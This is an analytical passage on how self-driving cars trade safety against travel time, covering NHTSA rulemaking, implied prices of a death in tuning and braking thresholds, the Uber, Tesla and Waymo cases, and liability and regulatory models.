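In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, announced work on the agency's own requirements for driving behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" (things a self-driving car must be able to do) and tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and hopes to finish the work before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

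The government had scheduled a first request for comments for October 2026. In early November, Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* covered a proposal that addressed lamps and manual controls, but not how cars drive. In June, NHTSA had withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating self-driving vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

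An objective test can set the trade-off between safety and time without specifying a price or a delay. For example, a test might have a child-sized dummy step out a fixed distance ahead of a car passing parked vans, and require the car to stop before reaching it. The table assumes a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s². The last column shows the price of a death at which a planner would choose the same speed in the van case.

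| Distance to dummy | Highest speed that passes | Equivalent price of a death |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 19 km/h | $130 million |
| 10 metres | 30 km/h | $14 million |
| 15 metres | 39 km/h | $3.9 million |
| 20 metres | 46 km/h | $1.6 million |

An official could raise the fastest permitted speed by the same amount either by moving the dummy from 10 metres to 15 or by cutting the price of a death by more than two-thirds. Moving the dummy would probably attract less attention, although anyone could work out what it implied.

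### Breaking a traffic rule to reduce risk

Most of these rules require self-driving cars to obey traffic law, but obeying it sometimes increases the danger. For example, a car might need to put two wheels over a solid centre line to give a wobbling cyclist more room. Under the German act, a car that can continue only by breaking the law must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely, and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who can approve it remotely.

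That keeps a person responsible for the breach but takes time. If approval takes two minutes and delays six people, it costs $4, valuing each person's time at $20 an hour. A planner would accept that cost if waiting reduced the chance of a death by more than about one in 3.5 million. Two minutes is too long when a cyclist is already beside the car, so the software has to make emergency decisions.

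American courts have excused human road users in similar cases. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a car hit two people walking along a New York highway on the side the law forbade. They had chosen that side because traffic was much heavier on the other. The court held that their breach was not automatically negligent, because the law was meant to protect pedestrians and following it would have put them in more danger.

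A simple ranking of rules could give a car the same freedom. Gurney quotes computer scientist Raul Rojas's four laws for robotic cars, which require a car to obey traffic rules unless doing so would conflict with preventing injury to a person. But almost every manoeuvre carries some chance of injury, so a car that followed this ranking strictly could break traffic rules constantly because of tiny differences in risk.

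J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, bases his answer on the duty of care that drivers owe other road users. Traffic rules help drivers meet that duty, but careful drivers sometimes depart from a rule to meet it. A self-driving car may therefore do the same, provided it still meets its duty to everyone else. The car can cross the centre line to give a cyclist room if the opposite lane is clear. If a motorcyclist is approaching, the car should slow down and stay behind the cyclist, because it owes the motorcyclist the same care.

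A planner would often do the same, but for a different reason. The planner would also cross an empty lane just to save time if the expected benefit exceeded the risk, and might accept a small added danger to the motorcyclist to reduce the danger to the cyclist much more. The duty of care makes it harder to trade one person's safety for another's. But drivers owe only reasonable care, not complete safety, so an engineer still has to decide how far ahead the lane must be clear. The Hand formula is one way to choose that distance, but it brings back the comparison of costs that the duty seemed to replace.

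### When a jury sees the price of a life

A company that follows the Hand formula carefully will leave a record of doing so. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors wrote a memo about deaths in fuel fires. He took a maximum of 500 deaths a year, valued each at $200,000, and divided the total by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 per car. The memo was in evidence in 1999 when a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people burned when another car hit their Chevrolet Malibu and its fuel tank exploded. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion.

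One verdict can't show how much the memo mattered, because the jurors also heard about terrible injuries and a fuel tank that the company could have placed elsewhere. In a study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement, varying whether it had first weighed the cost against the lives at stake. Participants tended to punish the company more if it had done the analysis. They also awarded more when it had used a higher value for each life, perhaps because they treated that figure as a minimum for the punishment to exceed.

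This pattern would punish the safer company. In the van case, software that priced a death at $2 million would pass at about 44 km/h and kill nearly five times as many people per pass as software that used $14 million. If jurors started from the figure in the code, the company that used $14 million could face the larger award after a death, even though its cars passed more slowly to prevent one.

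Viscusi's participants read short descriptions and had no real company or victim in front of them, so the size of their awards is a poor guide to real verdicts. Judges can reduce punitive damages, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. English courts award punitive damages much less often, but they can do so when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed the compensation it would owe.

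That English rule also points to a reason for the jurors' anger that a planner could share. A company that compares the cost of a repair with the expected cost of lawsuits is minimising its own costs, while one that uses the full value of a statistical life is counting the victims' losses. This difference matters a great deal to a planner, but both calculations put a dollar figure on a death, and Viscusi's participants did not reward companies for using a higher one.

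A company would gain little legal protection by tuning its software by trial and error and never writing down a price for a collision, since anyone with access to the reward function can calculate the price it implies. The LeTS-Drive reward, for example, implied a price of about $390. If a car trained on such a reward killed somebody, the victim's lawyer could present that figure to the jury, and the company would have to explain why it had never done the calculation.

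## What follows when designers' own risk preferences are encoded?

LeTS-Drive's engineers probably never asked whether a collision was worth $390. A price that results from an engineer's adjustments gets less scrutiny than official prices do, even though it may depend on how that engineer likes to drive or what the employer wants to sell.

### Where a designer's taste gets in

Engineers who tune cost weights by trial and error stop when the car's driving seems acceptable to them. They often judge this from inside the car or from its camera recordings, where they can easily notice needless braking but not a slightly higher risk to a child who could have been behind a van but wasn't that day. An engineer who doesn't intend to favour passengers could therefore still do so by correcting only the faults he notices.

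Braking thresholds look more technical, but they also imply a price. Suppose the software estimates a probability p that something ahead is a person whom only hard braking would protect. Let H be the harm that braking prevents if somebody is there, and F the cost of braking hard for nothing, including discomfort and the chance that the car behind runs into the back. A planner would brake when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

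p > F/(F + H).

If F is $25 and H is $1 million (both invented), the car should brake once p passes about one in 40,000. An engineer who finds the car braking too often and raises the threshold to 1% is acting as if H were $2,475. Colleagues could easily miss this, because the code contains a probability and no dollar figure. A higher threshold can be reasonable when the car has time to brake gently or wait for another sensor reading, but not when it is about to hit somebody.

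When a car learns by imitation, somebody has to choose which drivers it copies. In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson describes workers grading videos of human driving for Tesla's cars to copy. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Passengers give those ratings, so a driver can earn five stars by being smooth and prompt, and a cyclist he passes too closely cannot lower his score.

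Developers can also ask people to compare possible manoeuvres, and then train the car to prefer the ones they liked. A common method gives each manoeuvre a score r, chosen so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If 73% of raters prefer passing the vans at 35 km/h to passing at 30, the faster pass scores one point higher. The score is the same whether the raters thought 35 was safe or were merely impatient. A child almost never appears in the clips they watch, so the faster pass usually looks fine. In 2025, Waymo released a set of difficult scenes with human raters' scores for alternative paths, so that researchers could test driving models against those scores.

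Default modes bring in taste at the last stage. A user who never opens the settings menu gets whatever the designer considered normal driving.

### The van case with the wrong weight

Suppose a designer copies the planner's formula for the parked vans correctly, except that harm to people outside the car gets a weight of w instead of one. The software then minimises a/v + wbv⁴. The lowest-cost speed was 30 km/h with a weight of one, and it varies with the inverse fifth root of the weight:

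speed = 30 × w^(−1/5).

Harm depends on the fourth power of speed, so it changes by a factor of w^(−4/5), while the cost of delay changes by w^(1/5). At the planner's speed, delay makes up four-fifths of the total cost and harm one-fifth. The true social cost, compared with the lowest possible, is therefore

0.8 × w^(1/5) + 0.2 × w^(−4/5).

| Weight on outsiders | Speed (km/h) | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total social cost | Deaths per billion passes |
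|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | +58% | −84% | +30% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 30 | | | | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 34.5 | −13% | +74% | +4% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 47.5 | −37% | 6.3 times as great | +77% | 7.6 |

If designers give expected harm half its proper weight, total cost rises by only about 4%, but that figure combines a gain for passengers with a larger loss for people outside the car. Over a billion passes, passengers save about 430,000 hours, worth almost $9 million, while people outside the car suffer about $12 million more in expected harm, or 0.9 of a death. The net loss is less than $4 million, about a third of the loss to people outside the car.

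Total cost changes so little because, near the planner's speed, the value of the time saved by going faster almost cancels the added harm. If a car exceeds the planner's speed by a fraction x, total cost rises by roughly 2x², while harm rises by at least 4x. At 10% over, total cost is up 2% and harm is up 46%. A company whose cars imposed three-quarters more harm on pedestrians than a planner would accept could still truthfully report that they came within 5% of the lowest possible social cost.

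Small distortions can also combine. If one engineer halves the weight on outsiders and another, working on a different part of the cost function, doubles the value of passengers' time, the car passes the vans at nearly 40 km/h. Harm is then three times the planner's figure and total cost is 21% higher, about five times the increase from either change alone.

Too much caution is also costly. A designer who gives outsiders ten times their proper weight saves about one life per billion passes, but the delay costs passengers $39 million, almost three times the official American value of preventing a death.

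### One taste in every car

Human drivers' risk preferences differ too. Suppose half the drivers on a street give strangers half their proper weight and pass the vans at 34.5 km/h, while the other half give them twice the proper weight and pass at 26 km/h. Expected harm, averaged over all the drivers, is then 16% above the planner's level.

Suppose a company models its fleet on one of these drivers, chosen at random. Harm from the fleet will be either 74% above the planner's level or 43% below it, on every pass. The average over many such companies is still 16% above the planner's level, but the street gets only one company's cars, so a child who crosses there faces the same risk preference every day. As with a shared software fault, adding more cars doesn't average the error away.

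Copying also makes the error easier to correct, because a company can change one number overnight, whereas nobody can adjust the habits of thousands of drivers. Setting the weight to one also removes the 16%. But somebody has to notice that the number needs changing, and the small rise in total cost makes that harder.

### Personal taste or the employer's interest

An engineer who hates dawdling and a company that wants more trips per day would both have the car pass the vans faster, so its speed can't show which of them was responsible, though other evidence might. Personal tastes should differ between engineers at the same company and follow them when they change jobs, whereas commercially motivated settings should change before a launch, after a competitor speeds up or after a crash.

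Commercial interest can favour caution over speed. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by General Motors' Cruise hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM has lost more than $8 billion on the company, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. An executive who had seen this happen might demand more caution than a social planner would, whatever the engineers preferred.

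Public records sometimes show what a company chose and the reason it gave, and occasionally support a guess about its commercial motives. They contain almost nothing about individual engineers' preferences, so in the cases below a "designer's preference" usually means the company's.

### Uber's braking rules

The most detailed record of such choices concerns Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out Uber's rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Limiting this second quantity, called jerk, keeps a ride smooth.

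When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held off hard braking for one second without warning the human operator. If the car could still avoid the crash after that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed; otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. The investigators found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads. A planner would agree, since a slower impact does less harm.

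In Tempe the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. The pause took up one second of that time, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. If the brakes had responded at once, braking without the pause would have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 to 35 mph, or to roughly a little over 20 mph with the higher jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later.

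Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian hit at 23 mph has an average 10% risk of death, rising to 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph. So the pause mattered, but the limit on jerk may have mattered more, and it has had much less attention.

Other parts of the failure were faults or omissions. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movement and so could not predict where she was going. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for ranking commands from two systems. The investigators named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment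 and supervision among the contributing factors.

Uber used the pause because it was concerned about false alarms, and that concern is partly about safety. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the previous 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The investigators did not connect those collisions with needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no reason could plausibly cause more of them.

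Uber also had commercial reasons to want a smooth ride. Streetsblog USA (2018) relayed Timothy Lee's reporting that Uber was rushing to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. It also relayed a report by The Information in which two anonymous sources said Uber had "tuned" the system to react less to unidentified objects. If these accounts are accurate, Uber's commercial interest explains the tuning better than an engineer's personal preference does. But both accounts are second-hand, and the official report doesn't settle the matter.

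Uber removed the pause after the crash and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. The pause may never have helped much, or other changes may have offset its removal. Uber had improved the rest of the software at the same time and was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where there was probably less to trigger false alarms.

### Tesla's rolling stops

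Tesla's rolling stop was more plainly a choice. From October 2020, cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll through some all-way stops, where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the American regulator, Tesla wrote that it had designed the software to do this when seven conditions were met. The driver had enabled the function, the car was approaching an all-way stop, it was moving slowly, visibility was good, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists.

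Those conditions show that somebody at Tesla had thought about the danger and tried to limit it, but the filing contains no estimate of the danger that remained. If rolling through a stop saves two seconds, that time is worth about 1.1 cents at $20 an hour. A planner who weighed this saving against deaths alone would allow the function if it caused fewer than one extra death in about 1.3 billion stops. Tesla knew of no crashes linked to the function, but at most 53,822 cars had received it over 15 months, which is far too little driving to establish a rate that low.

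Tesla announced in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that it had "proactively" issued a recall. According to its own filing, it made that decision the day after its second meeting with NHTSA about the function. Tesla does not explain in either document why it added the function. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, so the company may have been copying them, trying to please its customers or following an engineer's idea of sensible driving.

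A year after Tesla agreed to disable the function, it recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems still included failing to stop completely and not always following speed limits. A witness who sees a car roll through a stop sign therefore can't tell whether its designers programmed it to do so or something went wrong.

### Speed profiles with names

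Tesla used to let owners set a maximum speed for its driving software. Version 14, released in 2025, replaced that setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Each profile sets both the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Owners therefore can't combine a low speed with decisive lane changes.

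The profiles also change with software updates. Some owners complained that "Standard" was too fast, while others found that "Mad Max" sometimes drove below the speed limit. A driver who picked a profile that suited them may therefore get a different trade-off between time and safety a month later without choosing it. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called the old speed setting an "anti pattern" (a poor design solution) and said the company was trying to match individual drivers' preferences.

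Tesla first tried a "Mad Max" profile in 2018 and brought it back in October 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*, so the idea did not come from one recent team. The company said the profile offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next fastest one, as reported in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Tesla also reposted a social media message that recommended the mode to people running late. The public evidence suggests that Tesla was selling speed to customers who want it, though the designers may well have enjoyed building the mode.

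NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and said that the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). This makes the driver responsible for the speed but leaves open whether Tesla should have offered it.

Earlier that month the regulator had opened a wider investigation of traffic violations by cars using the software. The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), estimated that the investigation covered about 2.9 million vehicles. By December the regulator knew of 62 complaints, four media reports and 14 reports from Tesla, according to Asianet Newsable. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) told Tesla that the regulator would assess how well the software detected and responded to signals, signs and lane markings. That assessment is mainly a search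 for faults, so a speed that Tesla chose deliberately might pass it.

European regulators restricted the choice more directly. Tesla's software there had let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, so a car could aim for 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority confirmed that it had approved an update cutting the margin to 10%, or 33 km/h in the same zone, as reported in Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*. The margin now also resets to zero at the start of each trip, according to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*. Germany had asked for the 10% limit, while Sweden wants no margin at all.

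In the van case, a car doing 45 km/h causes about five times as much harm as one doing 30, and total social cost is 55% higher. A planner would choose 45 km/h only if harm to outsiders had 13% of its proper weight. At 33 km/h, harm is 46% higher than at 30 and total social cost only 2% higher, so on these assumptions the update removed nearly all of the excess social cost but left a noticeable extra risk for pedestrians. The driver still had to choose the margin, up to a maximum set by Tesla.

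In *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that a Belgian road safety group tested the software around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists illegally. Lautier puts the share at 55% of the stretches tested. Some of the speeding could come from a generous margin over the limit and some from misread signs, and we would need the car's settings and logs to tell how much.

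Tesla's robotaxis would make a better test, because no owner can be blamed for the setting. In October 2026 the American regulator, NHTSA, began evaluating a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and rests on three links to video footage, with no reported crashes. If the allegation is true, either the company chose those speeds or the cars failed to recognise that the school limit was in force.

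### Waymo's assertiveness and needless braking

Waymo has made bolder driving a company policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive", which Waymo presented as necessary on San Francisco's crowded streets. This evidence comes from interviews, and Waymo has not published the weights or thresholds it changed, so outsiders can't calculate what value of safety the new settings imply.

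Bolder driving could bring a car closer to the planner's objective or further from it. Suppose Waymo's cars had been passing vans at 19 km/h, as if outsiders counted ten times, and the company raised their speed to 30 km/h. Harm would be 6.3 times as great, but total social cost would fall by 23%. A further increase of 11 km/h, to 41 km/h, would raise the total by about a quarter. Residents who notice that the cars have become pushier are right, but to judge whether the change brings the cars closer to the planner's objective, they also need to know how cautious the cars were before.

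There is no good evidence that this policy caused Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, Texas. FreightWaves reports that the school district counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped buses, five of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Because Waymo tried to remove the behaviour, it was probably a fault rather than a deliberate choice, although a general push towards assertiveness could have made it worse.

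Needless hard braking is the opposite error. Robotaxi passengers have reported sudden stops (Hively, 2026, *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*). In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's driver assistance after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, and in August 2024 Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis over hard braking.

These events could come from a fault that makes the software detect objects that aren't there, or from a designer's choice of a very low braking threshold. If F in the braking formula is $25 and H is $1 million, a designer who brakes at one chance in a million accepts up to $25 of discomfort and rear-end risk to prevent $1 of expected harm. The driver behind bears some of that risk, so a designer determined to protect strangers may endanger one to protect another.

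### People who program a car in advance

Designers choose a car's behaviour long before it is on the road, and experiments suggest that deciding in advance affects what people choose. In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch reported five experiments that compared people who programmed a machine with people who made the same decisions directly. In the driving versions, participants weighed their own comfort against a shared interest in the environment, for example when deciding whether to run the air conditioning. Those who programmed their cars in advance cooperated more than those who decided as they went along.

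The researchers found that programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent in people's minds, so they thought more about wider goals. Participants' earlier experience in the task also affected how they programmed. The effect of programming appeared in a version of the task without cars as well. It fits the simulator study in which people who programmed a car were more willing to endanger its occupants than people who drove it.

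In the fourth experiment of their later work on the risk of injury, the same three researchers found that participants were more likely to program a car to save five pedestrians over its driver if other people's cars did so too, and less likely if they didn't. A designer who sees competitors favouring passengers might therefore follow them, even without pressure from an employer.

These results are mildly reassuring about designers, because they suggest that making decisions away from the road makes people more considerate. But the participants were not engineers with a launch date, and they were choosing whether to run the air conditioning, which doesn't put anyone at risk of a collision. They also programmed cars for themselves, so they had to give up some of their own comfort to cooperate, whereas an engineer tuning a robotaxi gives up nothing personally, whichever way the trade-off goes.

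No published study appears to have measured the risk preferences of the engineers who build self-driving cars. The interviews by Suryana and colleagues come closest, but only six of their 18 specialists worked in industry. The researchers asked what a car ought to consider and defined a reason as something that justifies an action, not what motivates the person. An engineer can sincerely put safety first in an interview and still raise a braking threshold after a jolting test ride.

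A company could check fairly cheaply whether its fleet's speed reflects its engineers' own risk preferences. It could give several engineers the same van test that researchers could give residents, and ask each of them separately to pick a speed for the fleet. If their answers varied widely, the fleet's speed would depend on who did the tuning. If they agreed with one another but the cars on the road went faster, the employer's interest would be the more likely explanation for the difference.

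## Can liability or regulation lead makers to the planner's objective?

A company that wants its cars to drive faster than a planner would choose usually has a financial incentive. A government can change that incentive by making the company pay for the harm its cars cause, or it can regulate the driving policy directly.

A company minimises its own expected cost, not everybody's. Suppose that in the van case it pays a share w of the harm and earns a share m of the value of the time its passengers save, through higher fares and extra trips. Its most profitable speed is then

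speed = 30 × (m/w)^(1/5) km/h.

A company that earns the full value of time but pays for only half the harm passes the vans at 34.5 km/h. One that pays for all the harm but earns only half the value of time passes at 26 km/h, which is slower than the planner would go. A company picks the planner's speed whenever the two shares are equal, even if both are below one. Raising damages to the full value of the harm could therefore make a company too cautious if it earns little from faster trips.

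### A car that minimises its maker's damages

The legal scholar Bryan Casey argued in a 2017 article, "Amoral Machines", that companies will design robots to act like the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. If so, legislators could change how the robots behave by changing how much companies must pay for harm. But the damages that courts award are often a poor measure of harm.

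In many American states, the damages for a death depend heavily on what the victim would have earned. Suppose damages are $3 million per death in a rich neighbourhood and $1 million in a poor one, and a company's cars minimise the combined cost of delay and damages. The cars would pass the vans at 41 km/h in the rich neighbourhood and 51 km/h in the poor one, where they would kill 2.4 times as many people per pass. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because an algorithm trained on the cost of past claims could learn the pattern from their locations alone.

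English damages for a child's death are lower still. The parents receive a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020, and can also claim funeral costs. The award is about 1/160 of the official British price of a death. If a death cost the maker only this award, the van case would give a speed of more than 100 km/h, so nearly all of the slowing would have to come from speed limits, reputation and the cost of injuries.

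Severe injuries can cost a company far more than deaths, because survivors may need care for life. Suppose, using invented figures, that a death costs £20,000 in damages and a catastrophic injury £10 million, and that a child hit at 50 km/h has a 50% chance of dying and a 20% chance of a catastrophic injury, while at 40 km/h both chances are 25%. Braking from 50 to 40 km/h before the impact would halve the risk of death but raise expected damages from about £2.0 million to £2.5 million. Slowing down earlier would also prevent some collisions, which reduces both kinds of claim. But once a crash is unavoidable, a car programmed to minimise damages might not brake.

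Some harm never leads to a payment. If victims collect in only one case in four, courts can restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm in the cases they see. That doesn't help with losses nobody sues over, such as a cyclist's fright or the delay to the cars behind. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, so one with $100 million in assets has little reason to care about the last $900 million of a $1 billion loss from a shared software fault, unless the government makes it buy insurance.

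### When two automated cars collide

When automated cars hit each other, liability can give people too little reason to prevent crashes, even if damages are measured perfectly. Under ordinary strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless. In Shavell's example, a crash costs A and B $25,000 each. A pays B $25,000 and B pays A $25,000, so each ends up $25,000 worse off, as they would with no liability. Because each bears only half of the crash's $50,000 cost to society, both buy cars that aren't safe enough and travel too much.

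Making manufacturers liable changes nothing in this model. A's manufacturer pays B and recovers the money from A through a mileage fee of $375 per 1,000 miles, while B's manufacturer compensates A for A's own losses. A still pays $25,000 per crash on average. Shavell shows that manufacturers have just as strong a reason to prevent crashes without liability, because buyers then bear their own losses and will pay more for a safer car.

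His remedy is for each side to pay damages to the state instead of to the other side. A then bears a $25,000 loss and pays the state another $25,000 for B's loss, so the crash costs A $50,000, the same as it costs society.

| Rule | What a crash costs A | Safety of A's car | A's mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | Too low | Too high |
| Strict liability to the other party | $25,000 | Too low | Too high |
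| Maker liable to the other party only if its car is not safe enough | $25,000 | Right | Too high |
| Strict liability to the state | $50,000 | Right | Right |

Liability for unsafe cars does well on safety in the table because the model assumes courts know the right standard to enforce. Shavell doubts that real courts could determine, for example, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. Under strict liability, courts don't need to decide this, because the maker gains from any improvement that prevents more harm than it costs, even if courts don't know the improvement is possible.

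Shavell's model covers only crashes between two automated cars, but he argues that paying damages to the state would also give the right incentives in accidents involving human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. The result depends on damages matching the harm, buyers knowing how safe each car is, and people choosing independently. A robotaxi company doesn't meet the last condition, because it sets one policy for a whole fleet. If two of its cars collide, the company pays the state $50,000. Its passengers bear their own losses of $50,000, and they will pay less to ride because of that risk. The company therefore treats the crash as costing $100,000, twice the actual harm, and becomes too cautious. Ordinary strict liability would give it the right incentive here, since its only cost would be the $50,000 it paid its passengers.

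Ordinary strict liability also works reasonably well for the child behind the vans. Hitting her would do almost no harm to the people in the car, so a company that compensates her in full bears nearly the whole cost. Shavell thinks the usual rules may be good enough wherever one side suffers most of the harm, as long as careless victims can't collect damages. So for everyday driving near pedestrians, the size of the damages is a bigger problem than who receives them.

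Paying the state has other drawbacks. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance, though Shavell considers this a cheaper way to compensate them than lawsuits. A and B would also save $50,000 between them by hiding their crash, so the state would have to require reports from the cars' electronic records. Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser call the rule "somewhat unrealistic". They also describe a 2022 proposal by Guerra and colleagues under which the manufacturer pays whenever everybody else took due care, which gives efficient incentives under certain conditions. One advantage of paying the state is that it could charge the official price of a death instead of the victim's lost earnings, since the money would no longer compensate a particular family.

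### When human drivers relax

Unlike Shavell's model, the one in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) includes human drivers. A lawmaker first decides how to divide the loss from a crash, aiming to minimise a weighted sum of crash losses and the cost of precautions. A manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors will be, weighing their cost against the crash losses it will bear. Finally, the human drivers choose how much care to take, weighing the effort against their share of the losses.

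Let c be the care each side takes and s the standard the law sets for it. The manufacturer's share of the loss in a crash between an automated car (A) and a human driver (H) is

(s_A/c_A) / (s_A/c_A + s_H/c_H).

Suppose the automated car takes twice as much care as the human driver. The manufacturer pays a third of the loss if the law holds both to the same standard, and half if the standard for the automated car is twice as high.

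In the paper's numerical example, with equal standards, the manufacturer fits better sensors as the share of automated cars in traffic rises to about 70%, and human drivers respond by taking less care around them. These drivers are always less careful around automated cars than around one another. Crashes and social cost still fall as automated cars spread, so the drivers' reduced care offsets only part of the benefit.

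The law that minimises social cost does not minimise crashes. While automated cars make up less than half of traffic, the lawmaker sets a stricter standard for human drivers, and the manufacturer fits cheaper sensors. Compared with equal standards, this slightly raises the crash rate but slightly lowers social cost, because the savings on precautions exceed the cost of the extra crashes. Separate lanes for automated cars always lower social cost in the example, but they raise the crash rate until automated cars reach about 60% of traffic, because a manufacturer whose cars never meet human drivers fits worse sensors.

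Di, Chen and Talley chose the parameters behind these results, partly to give the model a single solution. They tried to match the crash rates to real data, but they report 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents as a rate of 0.08 instead of 0.008. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than their size. The model has no pedestrians, and human drivers always know which cars are automated. It also has only one manufacturer, which bears the whole loss when two of its cars collide, so Shavell's problem with ordinary strict liability never arises.

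### Favouring passengers to win them over

A planner who cares about total harm may have to consider who will ride in the cars. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues found that people wanted to buy cars that protect their passengers. In an abstract reproduced in *Driving on autopilot*, they warn that requiring cars to minimise harm could therefore increase casualties, because people would put off adopting a safer technology. Companies face pressure both to protect passengers and not to favour them over other people. According to *Whose Life Should Your Car Save?*, Mercedes reversed its position soon after a statement that its cars would put passengers first.

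Feess and Muehlheusser model the regulator's problem in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Cars that minimise harm give the best outcome once an accident is unavoidable, but fewer people adopt them. The regulator therefore looks for a "second-best" level of passenger protection, the best available given how people will respond. That level depends on how much safer the automated cars are, how much drivers care about other people, and how reluctant they are to switch. According to the abstract of the published version, the regulator has to set a rather high level of protection if it wants more people to adopt the cars.

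Automated cars that favour their passengers can lead to fewer deaths overall than cars that minimise harm, if enough people adopt them. In an invented example, human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles, harm-minimising cars cause 4, and passenger-favouring cars cause 5. If harm-minimising cars make up 40% of traffic and humans drive the rest, the average is 7.6 deaths per billion miles. Passenger-favouring cars bring the average below that if they make up more than 48% of traffic.

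Feess and Muehlheusser find that safer cars can justify either more passenger protection or less. Suppose the death rates in the example fall to 1 for harm-minimising cars and 2 for passenger-favouring ones. If 40% of people would still adopt the harm-minimising cars, the passenger-favouring ones now need just over 45% adoption to reduce deaths further, because each person who switches prevents more deaths than before. But if the improved safety persuades 90% to adopt the harm-minimising cars, the average is 1.9 deaths. Favouring passengers would then be worse even if everybody switched, because the average would be 2.

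The argument is weaker for everyday driving. Suppose robotaxis pass the vans at 30 km/h and make 40% of the trips, while human drivers make the rest at 40 km/h and are as dangerous as robotaxis at any given speed. Raising the robotaxis' speed to 34.5 km/h would reduce deaths only if their share of trips rose above 61%. Passengers would save 1.6 seconds on that street, which is unlikely to persuade many people to switch, although similar savings over a whole trip might. A government could also attract passengers by subsidising rides, without exposing pedestrians to more danger.

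### A goal function set by government

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, propose that governments write the objective themselves, as "ethical goal functions" that public bodies define with help from citizens and interested organisations. They argue that nobody can write a traffic rule for every situation, and that a car trained only on examples doesn't learn the reasons behind those examples and can't justify what it does. Under an ethical goal function, a car could exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement when doing so lowered the overall risk. The functions could differ between regions and change over time.

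Requiring companies to install an official cost function is the most direct way to impose a planner's objective, but the result would depend on each country's official price of a death. In the van case, the best speed is 40 km/h at the British price and 30 km/h at the American one. However, a company could install the official function and still control everything that goes into it. If its software estimated the danger at a tenth of the true level, the car would pass at 47 km/h even though the company hadn't changed the official price. The company could also let the function choose only among 40, 45 and 50 km/h, and it would pick 40.

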